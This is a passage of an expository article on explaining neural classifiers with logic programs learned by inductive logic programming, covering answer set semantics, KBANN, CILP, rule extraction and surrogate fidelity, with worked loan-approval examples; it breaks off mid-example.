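# Explaining Neural Classifiers with Learned Logic Programs

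## Neural classifiers and the logic programs that describe them

A neural classifier is a model that assigns inputs to classes, for instance loan applications to "accept" or "reject", by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic units. Training adjusts the weights, the strengths of the connections between these units, until the outputs fit a set of examples. A logic program is a set of if-then rules over named facts, from which a computer derives conclusions. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine-learned decisions understandable, use logic programs to describe neural classifiers. They run a trained network on many inputs, record the class it assigns to each, and have a rule learner look for a short logic program that assigns the same classes. People can read such a program far more easily than the network's weights.

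The rule learners come mainly from inductive logic programming (ILP), the branch of machine learning that learns logic programs from examples. Several produce programs in answer set programming (ASP), a kind of logic programming well suited to rules that hold by default but have exceptions.

### A loan network and its two rules

Dasgupta, Halim and colleagues (2025), in *P2C*, describe a bank whose classifier takes five features of each applicant: age, debt, loan duration, bank balance and credit score. A rule learner extracts two grounds for rejection from it, a balance under $60,000 and a credit score under 620. In the notation of logic programming they look like this:

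```
reject_loan(X) :- bank_balance(X, B), B < 60000.
reject_loan(X) :- credit_score(X, S), S < 620.
```

John, an applicant, has $40,000 in the bank and a score of 599, so both rules apply to him. He can see from the rules that a larger balance alone would not get him the loan.

The case is an invention, and Dasgupta and colleagues do not specify the classifier. Suppose it is about the smallest network that could do the job, with one hidden unit (a unit between input and output) that computes

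balance + 200 × credit score

and an output of "accept" whenever the total reaches 184,000. Networks of this size are not absurd. Setiono, Baesens and Mues (2011), in *Rule extraction from minimal neural networks for credit card screening*, found that as few as one hidden unit gave good predictions, and that concise rules were then easier to obtain.

John's total is 159,800, and both the network and the program reject him. The network also accepts anyone who passes both rules, since 60,000 + 200 × 620 is exactly 184,000, the network's threshold. But an applicant with $50,000 and a score of 800 reaches 210,000. The network accepts her and the program rejects her, because a high score can offset a low balance in the network but not under the two rules. If the network accepts 60 of 1,000 applicants whom the program rejects, the program reproduces the other 940 decisions.

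Such a network is *subsymbolic*, meaning that it computes a class numerically and none of its numbers stands for a statement such as "the balance is too low". A person can still understand the formula for a network with a single hidden unit. With a thousand hidden units, each mixing all five features, the effect of the balance depends on the other features, and a loan officer could answer almost none of their questions by reading the weights, even though the weights describe the network completely. The logic program uses the bank's own vocabulary, so an auditor can check each rule against lending law, trace a given rejection to the rule behind it, and work out what change would reverse it. The drawback is that the program predicts the network's decision incorrectly for 60 applicants.

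### Facts, rules and negation as failure

A *predicate* is a name for a property or a relation, and logic programmers write the number of its arguments after a slash, as in `reject_loan/1` and `credit_score/2`. A predicate with its arguments filled in is an *atom*. A *fact* is an atom that is unconditionally true in the program, such as `credit_score(john, 599).` A *rule* has the form `head :- body`, where `:-` means "if" and commas in the body mean "and". Words that start with a capital letter are *variables*, and a rule holds for every value of its variables, so the two loan rules also apply to new applicants. Rules with the same head are alternatives. Dreossi (2025), in *Bridging Deep Learning and Logic Programming for Explainability through ILP*, adds the *constraint*, a rule without a head that excludes any situation in which its body is true.

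Rule bodies may also contain `not`, which in a logic program means *negation as failure*. `not bankrupt(ann)` holds when the program cannot derive `bankrupt(ann)`. This is weaker than a proof that Ann is solvent, because the bank's records may contain no information about her. Negation as failure makes it possible to write default rules, such as "accept every applicant unless there is a reason not to", without having to disprove every possible objection first.

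### Answer sets

With `not` in the language, the meaning of a program threatens to become circular. Whether an atom follows may depend on whether another atom fails to follow, which may in turn depend on the first. In 1988 Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, resolved this by a procedure of guessing and checking. Guess a set M of atoms that might be everything true. Then simplify the program in the light of the guess:

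1. delete every rule whose body contains `not b` for some atom b in M;
2. delete the remaining `not` expressions from the bodies of the rules that are left.

The result is the *reduct* of the program. Because the reduct contains no negation, it has a single smallest model, which we find by starting from the facts and applying the rules until nothing new appears. If that model is M, then M is a stable model, later also called an *answer set*.

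Take a program with a default, an exception and a rule for everyone left over:

```
applicant(ann).  applicant(john).  low_score(john).
accept(X) :- applicant(X), not barred(X).
barred(X) :- low_score(X).
reject(X) :- applicant(X), not accept(X).
```

A sensible guess for M is the three facts together with `barred(john)`, `accept(ann)` and `reject(john)`. To build the reduct, first replace X by each of the two names, which gives six rules. The rule for `accept(john)` contains `not barred(john)`, and `barred(john)` is in M, so it goes. The rule for `reject(ann)` contains `not accept(ann)` and goes for the same reason. Stripping the two surviving `not` expressions leaves:

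```
applicant(ann).  applicant(john).  low_score(john).
accept(ann)  :- applicant(ann).
barred(ann)  :- low_score(ann).
barred(john) :- low_score(john).
reject(john) :- applicant(john).
```

We can now derive `accept(ann)`, `barred(john)` and `reject(john)` from the facts. The rule for `barred(ann)` does not fire because there is no fact `low_score(ann)`. The result is M, so M is an answer set.

If M contains `accept(john)` instead of `reject(john)`, it fails the check. The reduct still omits the rule for `accept(john)`, because `barred(john)` is still in M, and no remaining rule derives `accept(john)`. M therefore contains an atom that it cannot justify, which the check is meant to rule out.

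If the bank now learns that Ann's score is also low and adds `low_score(ann)`, the conclusion `accept(ann)` no longer follows. In classical logic, by contrast, adding premises never removes a conclusion.

The loan program has exactly one answer set. Other programs have none, such as `p :- not p`, or several. For example, the program with the rules `p :- not q` and `q :- not p` has two answer sets, {p} and {q}. Gelfond and Lifschitz considered such programs outside their semantics, because nothing singles out one model as the right one. Answer set programming instead treats each answer set as one solution to the problem that the program describes.

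### Learning the rules from examples

ILP infers rules from conclusions, the reverse of running a program. An ILP task has four parts. The *background knowledge* B is a logic program that the learner may take as given. *Positive examples* are conclusions the finished program should yield, and *negative examples* are conclusions it should not. The *language bias* specifies which predicates, constants and rule shapes the learner may use. A *hypothesis* H is any program within those limits, and it solves the task if B and H together yield every positive example and no negative one.

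For answer set programs "yield" needs more care, as there may be several answer sets. In ILASP, a system that learns such programs, an example lists atoms that must be present and atoms that must be absent. A positive example demands that at least one answer set of B and H fit the description, and a negative example demands that none does. Law, Russo and Broda (2020), in *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*, illustrate this with three coins. Someone tosses them twice and sees heads, tails, heads and then heads, heads, tails. The background knowledge states only that c1, c2 and c3 are coins. From the two observations, each a positive example, ILASP learns

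```
heads(X) :- coin(X), not tails(X).
tails(X) :- coin(X), not heads(X).
```

which has eight answer sets, one for every way three coins can land. Both observations are necessary. ILASP looks for the shortest program that covers the examples, and if it had only the first toss, three bare facts about how the coins fell would be shorter. Law and colleagues then suppose that c1 never lands on tails and add a negative example to that effect. The learner responds with one more line, `heads(c1).`, and four answer sets remain. (How ILASP searches, and how it tolerates mislabelled examples by charging a penalty for each one it misses, matters more once a network supplies the labels.)

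In the loan case the background knowledge would list each applicant's features, the positive examples would be the applicants whom the network rejects, and the negative examples the ones it accepts. The language bias deserves the most attention. Suppose it allows a rule to compare a feature with a constant and nothing more. Then no short program matches the network exactly, because the network's limit on the balance slides with the credit score. The learner could still get every case right by brute force. Credit scores in the example run from 300 to 850, so 551 rules, one per score, each with its own balance limit, reproduce the network perfectly. If the language bias also allows addition and multiplication, a single rule does it:

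```
reject_loan(X) :- bank_balance(X, B), credit_score(X, S),
                  B + 200*S < 184000.
```

Two rules with 60 errors, 551 rules with no errors, and one rule with no errors can all describe the same network. The choice among them depends partly on the declarations someone wrote beforehand.

### Relations between parts

A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of questions about single features, could replace the two-rule program, because each applicant is one row in a table and the rules test columns of that row. Logic programs have an advantage over decision trees when an input has parts and its class depends on how those parts are related.

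Consider pictures of teapots, and a classifier for whether the pot faces right. A relational rule for it is short:

```
faces_right(I) :- part(I, S), spout(S),
                  part(I, H), handle(H), right_of(S, H).
```

An image faces right if it has a spout and a handle and the spout is right of the handle. A table of feature values might record the grid column of each part. On a grid ten cells wide, the spout is further right in 45 pairs of columns, and a description in terms of fixed values has to cover all of them. A wider grid has more such pairs, so it needs a new description. A person could add the feature "spout right of handle" to the table, but they would then have found the decisive relation before the learner begins. In ILP, the background knowledge can define `right_of` once, from coordinates, and the learner can apply it to any two parts of any picture.

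Rules may also refer to themselves. From examples of graphs that do and do not have a round trip through every node, Law and colleagues had ILASP learn the general definition of such graphs. Two of its lines define which nodes a route reaches:

```
reach(V0) :- in(1, V0).
reach(V1) :- reach(V0), in(V0, V1).
```

A node counts as reached if the route leads to it from node 1 or from a node already reached. This definition works for any number of nodes, and no table with a fixed number of columns can express it.

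### Surrogates, fidelity and regions

A *post-hoc* explanation is constructed after training, without altering the model. It commonly takes the form of a *surrogate*, a readable model trained to reproduce another model's outputs. In an example from *ReasonX* (2026), a system that reasons over decision trees, a neural network is trained on the original class labels and then predicts a label for every training case. A tree at most three questions deep is then trained on those predictions. Dasgupta and colleagues follow the same procedure but use a logic-rule learner instead of a tree. If the classifier already consists of rules, they use those rules directly.

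*Fidelity* measures how often the surrogate gives the same output as the model it describes. Over a sample of n inputs,

fidelity = (number of inputs on which surrogate and model agree) / n

so the two-rule loan program scores 940/1,000, or 0.94. *Accuracy* is a different comparison, with the true answers in place of the model's. A surrogate that copies a network's mistakes gains fidelity by doing so and loses accuracy.

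How faithful a surrogate appears to be depends on the sample of cases used. *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (2024) describes a bank in a country of elves and ogres. Its black box accepts elves who earn more than ten coins a month and refuses everyone else. Customers are entitled to a surrogate, but the bank picks the cases from which the surrogate learns. If the bank leaves out all the ogres who earn more than ten coins, the rule "creditworthy if the salary is above ten coins" agrees with the black box on every case in the sample but omits species. Requiring agreement on every possible input avoids this dependence on the sample. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, distinguishes this functional equivalence from the empirical fidelity that most surrogates offer, and notes that how hard equivalence is to enforce depends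 heavily on the kinds of model involved.

A *global* explanation covers all the inputs of interest, while a *local* one covers only the surroundings of a single input. The two can differ sharply for the same network. An applicant with a balance of $44,000 and a score of 700 sits exactly on the loan network's limit. If her neighbourhood consists of applicants spread evenly within $10,000 and five points of her, the rule "reject if the balance is under $44,000" disagrees with the network in about 2.5 per cent of cases there. The global two-rule program rejects the entire neighbourhood, because everybody in it has less than $60,000. It therefore disagrees with the network on half of these applicants, although it agrees on 94 per cent of applicants overall. The local rule would do badly among applicants with a score of 500, for whom the network's limit is $84,000.

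Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, put these notions into one definition. They approximate networks that model people's tastes, using weak constraints (statements that add a cost to an answer set and so rank it), but the definition is general. Let f be the network's function, A a region of its input space, and 𝒯 a class of readable models. L(T, f, A) measures how badly a model T in 𝒯 approximates f on A, and Ω(T) measures how complex T is, for example by its number of rules. Fix a tolerance ε and a complexity limit κ. Then T is an *explanation of f on A* if

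L(T, f, A) ≤ inf L(T′, f, A) + ε  and  Ω(T) ≤ κ

where the infimum runs over every T′ in 𝒯. In words, T comes within ε of the lowest error that any model in the class can approach, and it is simple enough to read. If A is the part of the input space on which people mean to use the network, the explanation is global. If A is a ball of radius r around one input, it is local.

The infimum is over models of any complexity, including those far too long to read. Among programs that compare features with constants, the 551-rule program has zero error on the loan network, so the infimum is zero. The two-rule program has an error of 0.06, so it counts as an explanation only if ε is at least 0.06. With a smaller ε, there may be no simple explanation, which seems right for a network whose behaviour is complicated.

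The definition is more lenient than it looks in another respect, because it compares T only with other members of 𝒯. If credit scores were removed from the language bias, for example, the best remaining program might mispredict 30 per cent of the network's decisions. If that program were short, it would still meet the definition, even with ε set to zero. Fossemò and colleagues also describe an explanation in words, as a low-complexity model with high fidelity, which is a stronger requirement than the inequality. Anyone who applies the definition should report the error itself as well as how close it is to the minimum.

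### What a program can be about

A rule such as "reject if the credit score is under 620" can be a claim about the world (such people tend not to repay), about the network's outputs (it rejects such people), or about the network's internal computation (it compares the score with 620). Each claim needs its own evidence, and a program may describe one of these accurately but not another.

The 551-rule program agrees with the loan network on every possible applicant, but it misdescribes how the network reaches its decisions. The network adds two quantities and compares the total with a limit, and nothing in it corresponds to 551 separate cases. If someone changes the weight on the credit score from 200 to 150, the one-rule program with arithmetic needs the same change in the same place, while all 551 rules become wrong. The bank can't learn from either program who will repay, because both reproduce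 the network's decisions exactly, including any mistakes about borrowers.

What a learned program describes depends first on where its labels came from. Fossemò and colleagues use the same learner to approximate a person's taste, with the person's choices between pairs of recipes as labels, and to approximate a neural network, with the network's predictions for such pairs as labels. The two resulting theories could look alike on paper, but they can differ widely in practice. On a set of medical insurance costs, *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports a linear surrogate that matched a network closely, with a score of 0.9186, but still underperformed on the true costs.

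Dreossi plans to learn rules from meteorological data and then use them to explain the forecasts of a neural network that is more accurate than the rules. Rules learned this way describe the weather, and it is easy to mistake them for a description of the network. They describe the network only to the extent that its forecasts match theirs, which has to be measured separately. Because the network is more accurate, some of its forecasts must differ from those of the rules.

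Claims about a network's internal computation need to be tested inside the network. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which examines large networks pretrained to make predictions from tables, sets four criteria for a rule that describes such a model. One is that the rule's accuracy, averaged over 49 datasets, must be within three percentage points of the model's. Another, causal criterion is that the rule must still match the model's behavior after researchers disable every component the rule doesn't name, for example by flattening the attention pattern (how strongly the network weighs each part of its input) in every layer but one. A rule would fail this test if it matched the original model's outputs but the model computed them in components the rule doesn't name.

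Nobody could run that test on the two-rule loan program, because its rules refer to bank balances and credit scores, not to any part of a network. Dasgupta and colleagues nevertheless write that their extracted rule set "captures the decision logic responsible for the undesired outcomes". Their extraction step gives the rule learner only the applicants' features and the classifier's labels. These are evidence about which applicants the classifier rejects, but they cannot establish whether it uses anything like those rules to reject them.

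## The neural-symbolic research programme and its interest in explanation

Researchers in neural-symbolic (or neurosymbolic) AI, which combines neural networks with logic, have long tried another way of getting rules that match a network's inner workings, by starting with rules in the network. They write what they know about a task into a network as rules, train the network on examples, and read out a revised set of rules. Shavlik (1992), in *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, calls these steps insertion, refinement and extraction. The extracted rules can go into the next network, so the steps form a cycle. Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, propose using this cycle to debug networks. A data scientist who finds a bad extracted rule corrects it and injects the new version.

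Early neural-symbolic researchers mainly wanted to use data to repair imperfect expert knowledge, and explanation was at first a means to that end. Experts can't use a repaired rule that they can't read, so researchers needed to extract readable rules from the trained networks.

### KBANN: a network in the shape of its rules

Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik built KBANN (short for "knowledge-based artificial neural networks") at the University of Wisconsin around 1990. It turns a set of rules into a network whose connections follow the rules. Shavlik gives a small example:

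```
a :- b, c.
b :- d, e, f.
c :- f, g.
```

The facts `d` to `g` become input units, the intermediate conclusions `b` and `c` become hidden units, and `a` becomes the output. The network also has an input `h`, which does not appear in any rule.

Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, subtracts a threshold, and passes the result x through the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−x), which is near 1 when x is large and near 0 when x is very negative. KBANN puts heavy weights on the links specified by the rules and chooses thresholds so that a unit becomes active only if the body of its rule is true. For example, with heavy weights of 4 and a threshold of 10, the unit for `b` computes the "and" of `d`, `e` and `f`. If all three are true, x is 12 − 10 = 2 and the unit outputs 0.88. If only two are true, x is 8 − 10 = −2 and it outputs 0.12. Where several rules share a conclusion, KBANN adds a unit for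 each rule, and any one of these can activate the conclusion.

KBANN also adds links with weights at or near zero where the rules have none, such as from `h` to `b`. Training can then change the rules. If the weight from `h` to `b` moves from 0 to −4, unit `b` no longer activates when `h` is true, so the rule has in effect gained the condition `not h`.

In *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences*, Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik (1990) started with roughly correct rules for splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. They then used training to correct the rules. Shavlik reports a similar pattern in four domains. With few training examples, KBANN's networks made fewer errors on new cases than networks that started from random weights. With enough examples, the error rates converged, so the rules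 substituted for some of the training data.

The rules do not have to be very good to help. Towell deliberately damaged a set of them, and they still helped until he had added 50 per cent more conditions, all spurious. When he deleted conditions instead, the benefit was gone after 25 per cent. Training evidently removes false conditions more easily than it finds missing ones.

### CILP: a network that computes an answer set

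In 1999, Artur d'Avila Garcez and Gerson Zaverucha published a translation from logic programs to neural networks, with a proof of its correctness. Their system, CILP (Connectionist Inductive Learning and Logic Programming), accepts programs with negation as failure. It creates one hidden unit for each rule, and an input unit and an output unit for each atom. Activations range from −1 to 1. An atom counts as true if its activation is above a limit A and false if it is below −A.

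A condition in the body of a rule gets the weight W, or −W if it stands under `not`. A rule with k conditions gets the threshold

(1 + A)(k − 1)W / 2

Take the loan program with a default and an exception, written for John alone:

```
applicant.  low_score.
accept :- applicant, not barred.
barred :- low_score.
reject :- applicant, not accept.
```

With A = 0.5 and W = 5, the hidden unit for the `accept` rule has a threshold of 3.75. The rule's body is barely true when `applicant` is at 0.5 and `barred` is at −0.5. The unit then receives 2.5 + 2.5 − 3.75 = 1.25, which CILP's activation function, 2/(1 + e^−x) − 1, turns into 0.55, above the limit of 0.5. If John is barred, the unit receives at most 5 − 2.5 − 3.75 = −1.25 and outputs −0.55 or less. Its activation therefore never falls between −0.5 and 0.5, where the truth of the body would be undecided. The proof gives the size of W that ensures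 this for every rule at once, which is about 4.4 here.

The network then copies its outputs back to its inputs and runs again. Every atom starts as false. The first pass makes the two facts true. The second pass makes `barred`, `accept` and `reject` all true, because `barred` was still false when the network evaluated the rule for `accept`. On the third pass, `accept` and `reject` both become false. On the fourth, `reject` becomes true again, and nothing changes after that. John is barred and rejected, as in the program's answer set. D'Avila Garcez and Zaverucha proved that the network always settles on the program's only answer set for a class of programs that includes all those in which no atom depends on itself.

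The proof applies to the network as built, before training. Once training moves the weights away from W and −W, a hidden unit may respond to combinations of conditions that no single rule expresses, so researchers have to work out what the network now computes.

### Reading the rules back out

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, call extraction possibly the hardest of the three steps. They assume that every unit is either almost fully active or almost inactive, so that it behaves like a true-or-false statement. They also assume that training does not change what a unit stands for, so that the unit named `b` still means `b` afterwards. The second assumption usually held in the networks they examined.

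The obvious method is to search for sets of inputs that are enough to activate a unit. Suppose a unit `p` has links of weight 2 from `q`, `r` and `s`, a link of weight −2 from `t`, and a threshold of 3. The search returns four rules:

```
p :- q, r, s.
p :- q, r, not t.
p :- q, s, not t.
p :- r, s, not t.
```

A unit with 20 links has more than a million subsets of links to search. Towell and Shavlik limited the number of rules their version of this search could return, but it still returned about 300 for each of two molecular biology problems.

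Together, the four rules above mean that `p` holds if at least three of `q`, `r`, `s` and `not t` hold, which is hard to see from the list. Towell and Shavlik's method, MofN, looks for rules of this form directly. It groups links with similar weights, replaces each weight with its group's average, drops groups that make no difference, retrains the thresholds, and writes one rule per unit. On the biology problems, the resulting rules were nearly as accurate as the networks and at least as accurate as rules from methods that revise rules without a network. They do not match the network exactly, because many links too weak to appear in any rule can together change whether a unit activates. Towell and Shavlik concede that only an exact copy of the unit would rule out such errors.

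In a 1995 survey, Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle classified the growing number of methods. They called a method *decompositional* if it examines individual units and weights, as MofN does, and *pedagogical* if it treats the network as an oracle and learns only from its outputs. *Eclectic* methods combine the two, for example by using the weights to guide a learner that otherwise relies on the outputs. Ciatto and colleagues keep only the first two terms. They note that pedagogical methods work in principle for any classifier, while a decompositional method is tied to one kind of model. They expect decompositional methods to be more precise, however, because these have access to more information.

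TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Shavlik presented in 1996, is the best-known early pedagogical method. It grows a decision tree that imitates the network. Ordinary tree learners end up with too little data deeper in the tree, because each question splits the remaining cases. TREPAN avoids this by generating artificial cases that meet the current branch's conditions and having the network label them. It first extends the tree where many cases arrive and the tree still often disagrees with the network. The rule learner in the loan example is also pedagogical, but it can use only the cases it is given.

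### Sound extraction and its cost

In 2001, D'Avila Garcez, Krysia Broda and Dov Gabbay published a rule-extraction method that they proved to be *sound*, meaning that whenever an extracted rule applies, the network gives the output the rule states.

For example, the loan network accepts an applicant if the balance plus 200 times the credit score reaches 184,000. The rule "reject if the balance is under $60,000 and the score is under 620" is sound, because the total for such an applicant always falls short. It covers John but not someone with $100,000 and a score of 400, whom the network also rejects. A rule set that covers every rejection is *complete*. The two-rule program, which rejects on either ground alone, is complete but not sound, since it also rejects 60 applicants whom the network accepts. An auditor needs soundness to prove that the network rejects a certain group, and completeness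 to be sure of having seen every ground for rejection.

The 2001 method's extraction is sound and complete for *regular* networks, in which each input pushes the output in only one direction. In the loan network, for example, a higher balance always helps. Other networks must be split into regular pieces, such as a single unit with its inputs. The method then extracts rules from each piece and combines them. The combined rules are still sound but may not be complete.

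The search takes a lot of computation because thirty yes-or-no inputs have over a billion combinations. Regularity avoids much of this work, since if a combination activates a unit, every more favourable combination does too and need not be tested. But a unit that becomes active when at least 15 of 30 conditions hold still has 155,117,520 minimal rules, one for each choice of 15 conditions. A single rule of the form "15 of these 30" can replace them all. However, training seldom leaves thirty weights equal, and averaging them, as MofN does, gives up the guarantee.

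### Rules about, inside and beside a network

Extracted rules describe a network that already works without them, but in many newer systems the rules take part in the computation. Rader and Russo (2025), in *A Survey of Neurosymbolic Answer Set Programming*, explain how one of these systems, DeepProbLog, trains a network through a logic program. In a standard exercise, the system receives two images of handwritten digits and is told only their sum. The network assigns probabilities to the digits, and the program contains the rule for addition. Suppose the network gives the first image a 0.9 probability of being a 1 and 0.1 of being a 7, and the second image 0.6 of being a 2 and 0.4 of being a 3. The probability that the sum is 3 is then 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If the correct sum is 3, training raises this probability, and with it the 0.6 probability that the second image is a 2, although nobody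 has labelled that image.

NeurASP does the same with answer set programs. For each training example, it lists all answer sets that agree with the label and adds up their probabilities. The list can reach about 10,000 answer sets per example when the task is to say whether a given digit occurs among four images, and Rader and Russo report that NeurASP exceeded a four-hour time limit on this task. In both systems, a person writes the rules. Differentiable ILP, which Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette introduced in 2018, learns them. It gives each candidate rule an adjustable weight, trains the weights as one would train a network, and keeps the rules with the largest weights.

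When a rule is part of the model in this way, it is always an accurate description of the step it performs. The sum is 3 because the program added 1 and 2. But the rule doesn't explain why the network classified the second image as a 2.

Rules can also replace a network for some of its decisions. *HyDI* (Flügel and Mossakowski, 2026) sorts molecules into the classes of ChEBI, a chemical catalogue. Its data contain 51,670 molecules and a hierarchy of 1,808 classes, 825 of which have no subclasses. A neural network predicts all the classes. For each class without subclasses, an ILP system called Popper also searches for a rule, learning from the molecules' true classes rather than the network's predictions. Popper has 60 seconds for each of three settings, which differ in how heavily they penalise false positives and false negatives. The network or rule that performs best on a separate set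 of molecules then decides that class, with ties going to the rules. One learned rule, for pyrazoles, requires two nitrogen atoms joined by an aromatic bond. HyDI translates the rule into English and highlights the two atoms in a drawing of the molecule.

Rules replaced the network for 314 classes. Flügel and Mossakowski measure the effect with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of true members the model finds. The average over all classes fell from 0.737 to 0.731, which they call a minimal loss. But that average includes 1,494 classes still handled by the network, whose scores can't change. For the 314 replaced classes, the average calculated from their figures is 0.66 for the rules and 0.69 for the network. For 24 of these classes the drop was severe, from 0.674 to 0.481. Some classes had only two or three members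 among the molecules used to choose between rule and network, so a rule could be chosen by luck.

Other rules failed because the language bias lacked the necessary vocabulary. For example, a diterpene is a terpene with 20 carbon atoms, and the language bias gave Popper no practical way to count to 20.

The explanations also depend on the network more than they seem to. A rule applies only if the network has already put the molecule in the parent class, so the explanation for a pyrazole begins by stating that the molecule is a diazole, with the note "not verified". Flügel and Mossakowski accept that we can't draw conclusions from their rules about how the network works, but they consider a direct explanation of the final decision more useful to chemists. That is reasonable where a rule makes the decision, but for the remaining classes HyDI doesn't make the network's decisions any easier to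 understand.

### The argument for the programme

In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) consider neurosymbolic methods the most promising path to AI that combines pattern recognition with robust reasoning, especially where explainability and trust matter. The case for the programme as a route to explanation has three premises: people reason with symbols, networks learn well from raw data, and there is a translation between the two that is short enough to read.

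People often classify without rules, which counts against the first premise. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people judge a robin to be a better example of a bird than a penguin is, which would make little sense if they were checking a definition. A supporter can answer that people need only be able to follow and check rules, however they recognise a bird. This weaker claim is probably true, but it doesn't imply that every rule is readable. Flügel and Mossakowski found their rules "not automatically understandable for domain experts", which is why HyDI translates them.

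The second premise is safe to assume for images and sound. It is weaker for data that already come as facts. A rule learner may do about as well as a network on such data, and if it does, there is a case for using a readable model from the start. Shavlik summarised the comparisons made around 1990 as showing only that networks were at least as accurate as decision trees on such tasks.

An opposite worry is that networks now reason well enough to need no help from logic. Belle and Marcus reject the view that "scaling is all you need". Some of the evidence on their side is quickly becoming dated. Rader and Russo report that GPT-4 solved 21 per cent of a set of logic puzzles by itself and 92 per cent when it translated them into answer set programs, but GPT-4 dates from 2023 and several generations of models have followed it. This dispute is about how well networks reason, and even if they need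 no help with that, people will still want explanations of their decisions, such as why a network rejected their loan.

The argument depends most on its third premise, which is also the least secure. CILP shows that every short program can be computed by some network, but it doesn't follow that every trained network can be described by a short program. For yes-or-no inputs some program always exists, even if it just lists every case, but the unit with 30 conditions shows how long it can get. KBANN had an advantage over most networks because its hidden units started out with names. A network that starts from random weights has no such names and may spread one concept over many units. Some later researchers have still tried to recover rules layer by layer or to find nameable concepts in the activations. Others have given up on translating the network and instead look for a short program that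 agrees with it most of the time.

### The state of the field

Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, started from 172 papers on language and vision published between 2017 and 2024. They compared seven neurosymbolic methods with purely neural competitors, each on an established benchmark, and the neurosymbolic method did worse on five. The gap was 20 percentage points in checking factual claims and 3.7 in detecting fake news from text and images. One of the two leads is hard to interpret because the systems were scored by different measures. Delvecchio and colleagues also complain that many researchers test a new method on toy tasks tailored to its strengths. Their comparison covers only performance, and a method that loses a few points may be worth having if it explains its answers. Judging that would require what Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano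 (2026) ask for in *Symbols and Neurons*, which is faithfulness reported next to accuracy and studies with users where the stakes are high.

Rader and Russo count 23 frameworks since 2020 that use answer set programming. In 11 of them, a person writes the whole logical part. Only two learn the rules and train the network together from scratch. Without labels for the intermediate concepts, such as the individual digits in a sum, the hardest images any framework has succeeded on are 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories.

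Even frameworks that learn rules start with a good deal of help. In a typical set-up for adding digits, the learner has little to discover, because the language bias allows at most three variables and the only conditions available are that the result equals a digit or equals the sum of two digits.

Rule extraction has been studied the longest. Ciatto and colleagues found 132 methods for extracting rules from trained models and 117 for putting knowledge into models, which is called injection. Nearly half of the extraction methods are pedagogical, meaning they use only a model's inputs and outputs. The rest are made for particular kinds of model, mainly neural networks, support vector machines and ensembles of decision trees. Most extraction methods handle only classifiers, and none addresses models that learn without labels or by trial and error. Working code was available for 27 of the 132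 extraction methods, compared with 60 of the 117 injection methods, so few of the results on extraction are easy to check.

Almost all the extracted rules are propositional, meaning they combine statements about single features, like the rules about John's balance and score. Some methods compare weighted sums of features, which would suit the loan network well. Ciatto and colleagues found practically no use of first-order logic, whose variables let a rule such as "the spout is to the right of the handle" apply to any two parts of a picture. Inductive logic programming can learn such rules using only the network's outputs.

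## Learning a logic program from a network's answers

Learning a program from a network's outputs is a pedagogical method, so it only requires being able to run the network, even on someone else's server. It doesn't require the original training data, because the network can label as many inputs as we send it.

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs.
2. Run the network on each input and record the class.
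3. Turn each input into facts.
4. Declare the language bias.
5. Run the rule learner on the labelled examples.
6. Run the program and the network on new inputs and count how often they agree.

### How each step can distort the program

The choice of inputs limits what the learner can find. If the network handles one applicant in a thousand unusually, a random sample of 1,000 applications has about a 37 per cent chance (0.999^1000) of containing no such case. Past applications are the natural source of inputs, but some of their features are correlated, which makes the effects of those features hard to separate. If nearly everyone with a large debt also has a low balance, a rule about debt and a rule about balance fit the labels equally well, and the learner may return the one based on a feature that doesn't affect the network's output. Drawing each feature independently solves this problem,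 but it also produces unrealistic applicants, such as 19-year-olds with two million dollars in the bank, and some of the learned rules will be about them.

Recording only the class discards how close each decision was, so an applicant one dollar over the limit is treated the same as one far over it. Some models also choose among classes at random, so they can give the same input two different labels. A program that gives one answer per input must then get one of those labels wrong.

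Turning inputs into facts can put a ceiling on fidelity. Suppose we record balances only in steps of $10,000. For applicants with a credit score of 700, the loan network's limit is $44,000, which lies inside the step from $40,000 to $50,000. If balances are spread evenly, the network rejects 40 per cent of the applicants in that step and accepts the rest. They all have the same facts, so no program can agree with the network on more than 60 per cent of them, however good the learner is. (Some researchers use feature attributions to decide which features to encode in the first place.)

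The language bias restricts the program further. D'Asaro (2026) warns in *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial* that the task may have no solution if the bias is too narrow, and the search takes very long if it is too wide. If a bank leaves age out of the declarations, the program will not mention age, even if the network relies on it. The rules will instead use whatever correlates with age. When several programs tie for the best score, the learner may return any of them, so a reader can mistake an arbitrary choice for a finding about the network.

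Fresh test inputs are easy to produce because the network labels them. With 1,000 inputs and 94 per cent agreement, the margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points. It is better to report agreement for each class separately, because if the network rejects 95 per cent of applicants, even a program that rejects everybody has a fidelity of 0.95. Anyone who uses the test inputs to choose the best settings also needs a new set of inputs to measure the final fidelity.

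### Program length against errors

A program short enough to read will usually disagree with the network somewhere, so the learner has to weigh errors against length. ILASP and FastLAS, a faster sibling system, do this with *noisy examples*. To the atoms that must be present (the *inclusions*) and absent (the *exclusions*), such an example adds a context C, the facts describing one input, and a penalty p. A hypothesis H covers the example if B, H and C together have at least one answer set that fits. The learner then looks for the H that minimises

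score(H) = |H| + the sum of p over all uncovered examples

where |H| is the number of atoms in H, counting heads as well as bodies. Law and colleagues introduced the penalties for data in which some labels are mistakes. A network's output can't be a mistaken record of itself, so in our setting the penalty has a different meaning. It is the number of extra atoms we would accept for one more correct prediction.

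Take a network with three yes-or-no inputs, x1, x2 and x3, that outputs yes on 100, 101 and 011 and no on the other five combinations. With a penalty of 2, the examples for 100 and 110 are:

```
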